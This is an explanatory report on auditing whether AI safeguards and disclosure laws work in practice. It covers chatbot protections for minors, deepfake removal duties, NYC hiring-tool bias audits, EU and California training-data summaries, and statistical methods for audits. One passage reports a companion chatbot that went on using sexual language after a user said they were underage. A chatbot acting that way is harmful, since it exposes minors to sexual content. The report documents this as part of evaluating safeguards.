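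The researchers reached the chatbots through APIs, so they did not test parental controls or age prediction in the companies' apps. They also assumed that the system already had the user's correct age. A company could do well in the experiment and still fail to protect a teenager whom its software misclassifies as an adult.

Users' accounts suggest that knowing a user's age does not always stop a chatbot from using sexual language. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes an account from a user who told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language anyway. This shows that such failures happen, but not how often or whether they became rarer after the companies' changes.

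The same study describes harm from the restrictions themselves. Some users supported stronger protection for minors but felt that a sudden, total ban took away something that helped them cope. They asked for time to adjust, alternatives, and narrower limits aimed at sexual content. These cases would count as successes in a test that measured only how many minors a ban kept out.

*Parental controls.* *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites press reports that Meta's own earlier research on social media found parental supervision did little to curb teenagers' compulsive use. Parental controls on a chatbot may be better at blocking a particular feature than at changing a habit.

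Testing after launch can lead to quick repairs. While investigating X, Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could, under specific conditions, see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed the problem immediately after Ofcom raised it. The flaw was unrelated to the reports about Grok, but similar checks could reveal gaps in chatbots' age restrictions. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced both research on AI chatbot services and regular tests of social media using fictional accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds.

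### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, with penalties of $53,088 per violation.

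A 2024 audit of X, described by Fontana and colleagues, provides a baseline from before the duty began. Reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright reports about similar content led to fast removals. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes University of Michigan research on AI-generated nude images that found the same difference. X was evidently able to remove images quickly when it had a legal reason to. The new act gives people shown in intimate images a similar legal way to get them removed, without requiring them to own the copyright.

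Within days of the deadline, all the major platforms had set up ways to request removal, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), although campaigners expected that strong compliance would require court cases. The FTC opened a complaint website and sent warning letters. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) gave instructions for people whose requests had gone unanswered after 48 hours.

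None of this measures how many images platforms remove on time. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to add figures on the act to their transparency reports. Outside testers could also repeat the earlier audits of X, but they would have to change the method, because a valid request must come from the person in the image or someone authorised to act for them. An AI-generated image of a person who does not exist would not qualify, so testers would need volunteers willing to let them post intimate images.

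Even perfect compliance with the act would leave many victims unprotected. According to Indicator, much of this material circulates on sites that are unlikely to cooperate, or in private groups whose disappearing messages victims can't see. The act also may not cover milder images. Reuters noted that its reporters had not asked Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could fall under the act, and many of the images CCDH counted showed people in swimwear or underwear.

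### Moving to other tools and sites

A restriction can look more effective than it is if people switch to other tools. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 abusive images a day before a restriction and 100 afterwards, but people now make 500 a day with other tools instead. Testing only the restricted tool would show a 90% reduction, although the total fell by only 40%. Grok users did not have to change products, because the app and website remained open. However, an image made there does not automatically appear in public under the victim's own post.

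*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looks for displacement after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened in each deepfake or AI-generated pornography section without the events, they used a combination of other pornographic sections of the same site that had followed the same trend beforehand. They then repeated the calculation for the other sections to see how often a gap of the same relative size appeared where none was expected.

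| Site and section | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 posts | Larger than in all 9 comparison sections |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 posts, +111 newly active contributors | Larger than in all 26 comparison sections |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 posts, +11 newly active contributors | Larger than in all comparison sections |
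| Website B, fakes | +17 posts | No |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 posts | No |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, partners and colleagues. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites without reducing it.

Their data clearly show that activity on these sites did not fall, but the evidence that activity moved there from MrDeepfakes is weaker. The researchers did not track individual users across sites. On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, before either event and around the time that UK online safety duties took effect. Image generators were also improving during these months, which would have raised activity in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

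The study also ended eight months before the removal duty began, so it tests the effects of announcing a law and closing a site, but not the effect of the 48-hour rule. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) has the same limit. It found that forum users knew about the act and continued anyway. They understood that the act applied to platforms and to people who share the images. Users who only taught others how to make the images, promoted the tools or requested images saw little reason to stop.

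## Laws that require companies to disclose

The Take It Down Act bans the publication of certain images. A disclosure law leaves the underlying practice legal and relies on publicity to improve the company's conduct. For that to happen:

1. The company has to recognise that the law covers it.
2. It has to publish accurate information where people can find it.
3. Someone who can use the information, such as a customer, job applicant, journalist or regulator, has to read it.
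4. That person has to respond, for example by going elsewhere, complaining or suing.
5. The company has to change what it does.

A company may also change in advance to avoid bad publicity, but only if it expects somebody to read the disclosure and react.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of disclosure laws into three gaps. In a specification gap, the law requires information that doesn't serve the law's stated purpose. In an enforcement gap, nobody makes sure that companies publish the information accurately. In an impact gap, companies publish accurate information, but this doesn't change anything.

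### Restaurant hygiene grades

Supporters of disclosure often cite restaurant hygiene grades. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades in 1998, which restaurants display at the entrance. Conditions for disclosure were unusually good, because health inspectors set the grades and customers saw them just before deciding where to eat.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose after the change and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became one of the best-known arguments for disclosure laws.

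In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed that the grades had caused the fall in illness. Using more hospital data, along with official disease reports, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness there was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. The same calculation showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

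If admissions fall from 1,000 to 800 in Los Angeles and stay at 1,000 in the rest of the state, the grades seem to have prevented 200 admissions. But if admissions also fall from 1,000 to 800 in a neighbouring county with no new grades, something else probably caused both falls.

The reanalysis removes the main evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital, though it doesn't prove that they were useless. Ho, also a co-author of Shen's, has since turned to AI disclosure laws, where the conditions for disclosure to work are mostly worse.

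### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which includes the later rules and guidance, an employer that uses such a tool must do three things:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias at least once a year;
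- post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

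Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's hypothetical examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and an employer with that result could comply with Local Law 144 by posting it, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. The employer doesn't have to offer candidates an alternative to the tool, but its notice must explain how to request one if it exists.

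For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the very top scorers. The table shows an invented case in which using the median makes a large difference.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | – |
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
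| Score in the top 20 and get an interview | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The published ratio would be a perfect 1.00, even though men were four times as likely as women to get an interview. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

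A hiring tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, with 30% each for an interview and a written test, so the law applies. The other gives all three equal weight and never lets the score overrule the other two, so the law doesn't apply. An applicant can't find out the weights, and neither employer has to explain its reasoning to anyone unless the city investigates.

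Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are not covered. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large study of the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published impact ratio below 0.8 would be useful evidence for the people suing.

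### Looking for the notices

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University looked for bias audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a job seeker would. The researchers checked everything the students found and then wrote to the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

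| Employers | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Despite these poor rates, the researchers could not say that any of the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no notice on its website might not use a hiring tool, might use one that falls outside the definition, or might send its notices by email, which the rules allow. It might also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the notice where it is hard to find, or have decided to withhold an unfavourable audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is following the law.

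It is unknown how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The 18 that posted their audits would be 90% of covered employers if 20 used one, but only 9% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The 5% figure may be too high for New York employers as a whole, because the sample came mainly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, and the researchers added some whose audits they had already found.

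Applicants would have struggled to use the posted audit reports. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the 13 distinct reports contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply. One employer posted its audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

### What the published bias audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the *Null Compliance* reports were below 0.8, but these reports may make New York's hiring tools look fairer than they are. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, though the employer may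 have stopped using the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The comparison is suggestive at best, because not all of that software scores or ranks people.

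In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and counts towards the 53% if just one of them is below 0.8.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations leave those people out. The earlier example, in which the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, could also include 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40/150, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool instead advanced all 50 women, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2.

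Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

Employers with too few real applicants to analyse may use test data. About one in six reports did, and some of those used scores from a random number generator, which can't measure how the tool treats people. Employers can also pool their data in one audit. This gives a larger sample, but applicants usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer they applied to.

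### The State Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The department examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results (Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post for the consultancy DCI). DCI sells bias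 audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

The 17 problems are potential violations, and one company could account for several. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so they had already acknowledged that the law covered them. But neither review examined the far larger group of employers that had posted nothing, where the worst violations would be.

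The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint line by calling the city's 311 number about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Operators often referred callers to other agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer. The vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026) reports that the staff made only 12 calls, so the true failure rate could be from about 43% to 95%. The same post reports that the department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years.

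The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Two complaints are very weak evidence that employers were complying, because the complaint line lost most of the test calls and, under the law, applicants rarely learn that a tool has assessed them.

### What changed in 2026

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of bias audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

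The department's refusal to look for violations matters most, because complaints reveal little about undisclosed tools. *Null Compliance* said in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to search for violations on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

The department now has more resources and a more aggressive leader. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, but his early priorities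 also include pricing, subscriptions and other worker protections. It is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to Local Law 144.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the law has made hiring fairer. *Null Compliance* argues that outsiders can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to see, because so many employers publish nothing. Comparing reports over time doesn't solve the problem, because Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and the reports often didn't show whether the tool had changed in between.

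*Null Compliance* reports one sign of a change in conduct. An employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs because of the law. Whether that helped applicants depends on how people made the decisions instead, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a report on how automated tools affect municipal employees, including the hiring process, but it doesn't cover applicants to private companies. The city government still had no complete inventory of its AI tools in August, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

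### Training-data summaries under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them. The summary must follow a template from the European Commission. The main aim is to help people enforce their rights, for example if a company has trained a model on their copyrighted work or personal data.

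Who is covered is clearer in Europe than in New York, because a company that releases a major model can hardly claim that it doesn't have one. A missing summary is therefore stronger evidence of noncompliance than a missing notice, though the deadlines complicate that judgment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026.

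Most large companies seem to have waited for that date. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had published none. Some had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three major providers for releasing new models without meeting the template's requirements, although all three had signed the EU's code of practice for such models.

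By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the number of public summaries had risen to 39, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had all published at least one. The legal duty had already applied for a year, so the timing suggests that the prospect of penalties persuaded companies to publish, although they had also released more models in the meantime.

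The lab believed another 20 models should have had summaries, not counting those with a 2027 deadline. That number depends partly on what counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna without major differences, one summary may be enough. The lab intends to treat them as separate because both are leading models that could pose serious risks. It found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, even though DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others had recently released models.

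### How the lab graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a system for grading public summaries of training content. Its 242 checks include 54 on general information about the provider and model, 46 on data collected from websites and 14 on data from users. The checks produce a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which covers whether people can find the summary, understand it and act on it.

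The lab graded 38 of the 39 summaries. Most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Its criticisms show why usefulness scored lower:

- Most providers said that they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which edition. Each edition contains different pages, so a writer can't look up whether their work was included.
- No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them.
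- Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Website owners need the name to block them.
- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, which doesn't establish whether it did.
- xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material from the training data.

Several summaries were also hard to find. The lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with the model's documentation.

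The template is partly to blame, because a company can fill it in honestly and still reveal very little. Open Future argues that the Commission weakened the template by accepting broad ranges for the size, composition and origin of the data, where precise figures would be more useful.

The grades come from a single research group, which designed the grading system and has campaigned for fuller disclosure. Its report does not include the providers' replies. The providers and the AI Office gave their views to Euractiv, which ran a headline describing the providers as "at odds with EU" over the disclosures. Anyone can check the group's strongest criticisms without relying on its grades, by opening a summary and seeing whether it lists websites or names a crawler.

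A summary could get a good grade and still be false. Shen and colleagues explain that outsiders can rarely confirm a description of training data by testing the finished model. A model may have been trained on a book without reproducing a passage from it, and a passage it does reproduce may have come from a website that quoted the book. The most reliable check would be to inspect the data itself, but the law doesn't give the public access to it.

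### California's training-data and frontier-safety laws

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include details such as the data's sources, the number of data points, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and whether they used synthetic data.

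Shen and colleagues, who examined both the act's design and compliance with it, consider this too general for many purposes. For example, a photographer may want to know whether a company trained its image generator on her pictures. A statement that the data includes copyrighted images doesn't show whether hers are among them. She would need a tool that checks whether a given picture is in the data. Such a tool would reveal much less than publishing the whole dataset, but the act doesn't require one.

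A separate California law, SB 53, has applied to the largest AI developers since January 2026. It requires them to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons. No one appears to have systematically reviewed compliance yet, as was done for the EU summaries. Outsiders could easily count the published frameworks, but it is harder for them to check whether a company follows its own, because that depends on internal tests and decisions. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they are better placed than outsiders to notice when a company breaks its published rules.

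## How to run an effectiveness audit after deployment

Auditors can test a label, a watermark, a usage policy or a disclosure law with much the same procedure:

1. Turn the announcement into a claim that evidence could contradict.
2. Choose which step of the safeguard to test.
3. Establish the right answer for every item in the test.
4. Add controls, including items the safeguard should leave alone.
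5. Work out how many items the test needs.
6. Collect the data and analyse them as planned.
7. Invite the company or agency to reply.
8. Publish the method, the data and the result.
9. Repeat the test when the safeguard or its surroundings change.

Auditors should settle the first five steps and the planned analysis before they collect any data. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit early results.

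### Turning an announcement into a testable claim

In June 2025, Meta said it was "building new technology to detect ads for nudify apps". Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* reports that at least 11,336 such ads had appeared on Meta's platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action on 1,616. Meta could present this as a success because it removed most of the ads, but a critic could reply that the ads had reached millions of people. The announcement didn't specify a population, outcome, period or threshold that would settle the argument, so an auditor has to supply them.

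| | Meta's announcement | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Ads for nudify apps | Facebook and Instagram ads that link to any site on a published list |
| Outcome | Detection | Removal within 24 hours of the ad's first appearance |
| Period | None | 1 March to 31 May |
| Threshold | None | 95% of ads |

The threshold is usually the hardest part to justify. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of performance baselines and thresholds among the gaps in the field. The report, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. An auditor can borrow a threshold from the law, the company's own statements or the best result a competitor has achieved on the same test.

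The auditor also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption. Suppose the claim is that a platform labels at least 90% of marked files, and an auditor uploads 40 of them. If the auditor presumes that the claim is true and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it, the auditor can reject it only if at least eight files go unlabelled. If the platform has to prove that its rate exceeds 90%, with the same risk of error, all 40 files must be labelled. A platform that labelled 33 to 39 of the files would therefore pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

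### Choosing the step to test

An auditor can test an AI label at any one of the five steps between the generator and an informed viewer, or test all five together. Testing them together measures how often the label works but doesn't identify which step failed. To find what to repair, the auditor has to test steps individually, though the result for one step can't establish that the label reduces deception.

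NIST's report sorts monitoring into six categories, which help to show what a proposed test would leave out. Applied to an AI label, they might look like this:

| NIST category | Question about an AI label |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the platform recognise a valid credential? |
| Operational | Does it still do so when uploads surge? |
| Human factors | Do viewers notice and understand the label? |
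| Security | Can an uploader remove the mark and avoid the label? |
| Compliance | Does the label meet the legal requirements? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are fewer people deceived? |

Access also limits the choice. Outsiders can settle some claims with public tools, but others require the vendor's cooperation or an institution that doesn't exist yet. User feedback is a poor substitute for a test. A participant in a NIST workshop warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer are mostly unhappy. The feedback that California requires providers to collect on their verification tools has the same weakness.

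### Planted content and sampled posts

An auditor can get test items by planting content or by sampling other people's posts. Neither method can replace the other because they measure different things.

| | Planted content | Sampled posts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item AI-generated? | The auditor knows, having made it | Annotators or a detector must judge |
| Which generators and edits does the test cover? | Those the auditor chose | Those people really used, mostly unknown |
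| Does the result reflect what users see? | No | Yes, for the searches or feeds in the sample |
| Can the auditor vary one thing at a time? | Yes | No |
| Which items does the test miss? | Uses the auditor didn't think of | Convincing fakes, and posts the platform has already removed |

Rijsbosch and colleagues used both in their 2026 audit, and only by comparing the two did they find signs that marks were missing or lost before upload.

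Auditors also need to decide whether to count sampled posts equally or weight them by views. If a platform labels one deepfake with 1,000 views and misses another with a million, it has labelled half of the deepfakes, but the labelled one accounts for only 0.1% of the views. An auditor who wants to describe exposure should report both figures.

Annotators should judge posts without seeing the platform's label, which could influence them. Simple agreement between annotators can look better than it is when the thing they are looking for is rare. If two people each call 10% of posts deepfakes at random, they will agree on 82% of posts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

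kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement, kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of annotators in the 2026 audit reached kappas of 0.59 to 0.69 on the main judgements before they discussed their differences.

The ground truth also has to be independent of the safeguard. An auditor who finds AI-generated posts by scanning for watermarks will miss every unmarked post. The posts found this way are the easiest for a platform to label, so the audit will overstate the share of AI-generated posts that the platform labels.

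### Genuine content as a control

The auditor needs to test genuine photographs and videos as well as AI-generated ones, because a platform that labelled every upload as AI-generated would get a perfect score on AI-generated files alone. The genuine files should match the AI-generated ones in subject, format and file size, and all the files should be posted in random order from the same kinds of account. Some of the genuine files should have ordinary edits, such as cropping or colour correction, because these have caused false labels in the past. Files that mix real and generated material belong in a separate group, since people can reasonably disagree about whether they need a label.

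The best genuine files are ones the auditor recorded. For text, an auditor can use documents older than the technology. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimated a detector's false-alarm rate on scientific papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced most of them. This is riskier for images, because photographs from old cameras may be easier or harder to classify than those from a current phone, which applies its own processing.

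### How many items to test

Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 14 of the 43 deepfakes (33%) from risk-related searches. A different random sample would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If auditors repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula for this interval works badly for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), its supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points. That paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives the Wilson formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

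[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 14 labelled deepfakes out of 43, this gives a plausible range of about 20% to 47% for the share of deepfakes the platforms were labelling.

To plan a more precise study, an auditor can use a simpler approximation, where *e* is the desired margin of error:

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

The auditor needs about 340 deepfakes to estimate an expected rate of 33% with a margin of five percentage points. Deepfakes made up 10.75% of the posts from those searches, so annotators would have to examine about 3,200 posts to find that many. If two annotators each spent five minutes on every post, the work would take more than 500 hours in total.

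A detector can reduce the work if the auditor uses it only to decide which posts people should examine. Suppose it flags 640 of the 3,200 posts, and these contain 90% of the deepfakes. Annotators could examine all the flagged posts and a random tenth of the others, and count each deepfake found in that tenth as ten. They would examine about 900 posts, and the margin would widen to about seven points, compared with more than nine for a simple random sample of the same size.

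Detecting a change takes more data than measuring a single rate. The auditor needs about 370 deepfakes in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 33% to 43% between two rounds.

The Wilson interval is especially useful for false labels, because a good platform may produce none. If a platform labels none of 50 genuine photographs, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 50 photographs are too few to rule out errors. The upper end of the Wilson interval is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or about 7%. The auditor needs about 380 genuine photographs with no false labels to bring the upper end below 1%.

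All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Planted files often aren't, because a platform that reads one file from a generator will probably read the next one too. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 36 labels on 59 uploads, which would give an interval of 48% to 72% if the uploads were independent. But the uploads came from only ten generators. If results within a generator have a correlation of 0.3, the 59 uploads provide only about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 41% to 78%. Adding generators therefore improves an upload test more than adding files from the same ones.

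### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Large audits can't rely on people to judge every item. In September 2026, Resemble AI searched Meta's public Ad Library for 509 companies and ran the images and videos it found through its own detector. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that the company scanned 37,768 files and flagged 3,379, or about 9%, as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of the flagged files came with ad text that mentioned AI. Resemble sells detection software and advertises it at the end of its report, so it benefits if people think undisclosed AI content is common.

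The share of files a detector flags usually differs from the share that are really AI-generated. The difference depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of AI-generated files it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of genuine files it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share has two parts:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

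Rearranging this gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If Resemble's detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 on these ads, a flagged share of 9% implies that the true share of fakes is (0.09 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.87, or about 6.9%. The other 93.1% of files would be genuine, and the detector would wrongly flag 3% of them. These false flags would make up 2.8% of all files and about 31% of flagged files.

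The result depends heavily on specificity. The table keeps sensitivity at 0.90 and the flagged share at 9%.

| Assumed specificity | True share | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 4.7% | 53% |
| 0.97 | 6.9% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 9.9% | 1% |

With a specificity below 0.91, the formula gives a negative share, which means that the assumed error rates can't be right for these files.

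Resemble wrote that "every rate is a floor", because it didn't check the sound in most of the ads. In a separate set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, sound alone revealed 62 of 142 fakes, so Resemble probably missed some fakes. But false flags raise the measured rate, so 9% is a floor only if there were fewer false flags than missed fakes.

The detector's mistakes affect the disclosure finding much less. Even if 31% of the flags are false, about 2,330 flagged files are AI-generated, and two disclosures among them is less than 0.1%. But the finding isn't a rate of lawbreaking. Resemble judged that only 70% of the fakes it classified looked like real photographs or footage and only 46% showed a person, so some of the files probably needed no disclosure under Article 50 or New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising. Rijo adds that Resemble couldn't determine where most of the ads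 had run. Resemble also checked 971 files for provenance metadata and found none, but platforms often strip it, so the advertisers may have included it.

The sample used to measure a test's error rates can be the largest source of uncertainty in a corrected estimate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) work through a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the test's specificity was measured in only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

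Resemble's scan would have the same problem despite its size. If the detector's error rates were known exactly, the 6.9% figure from 37,768 files would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If Resemble had measured those error rates on 100 AI-generated and 100 genuine files, the margin would be about 3.6 points. Scanning another million ads would barely reduce that margin, but testing the detector on 2,000 genuine ads instead of 100 would cut it to about one point.

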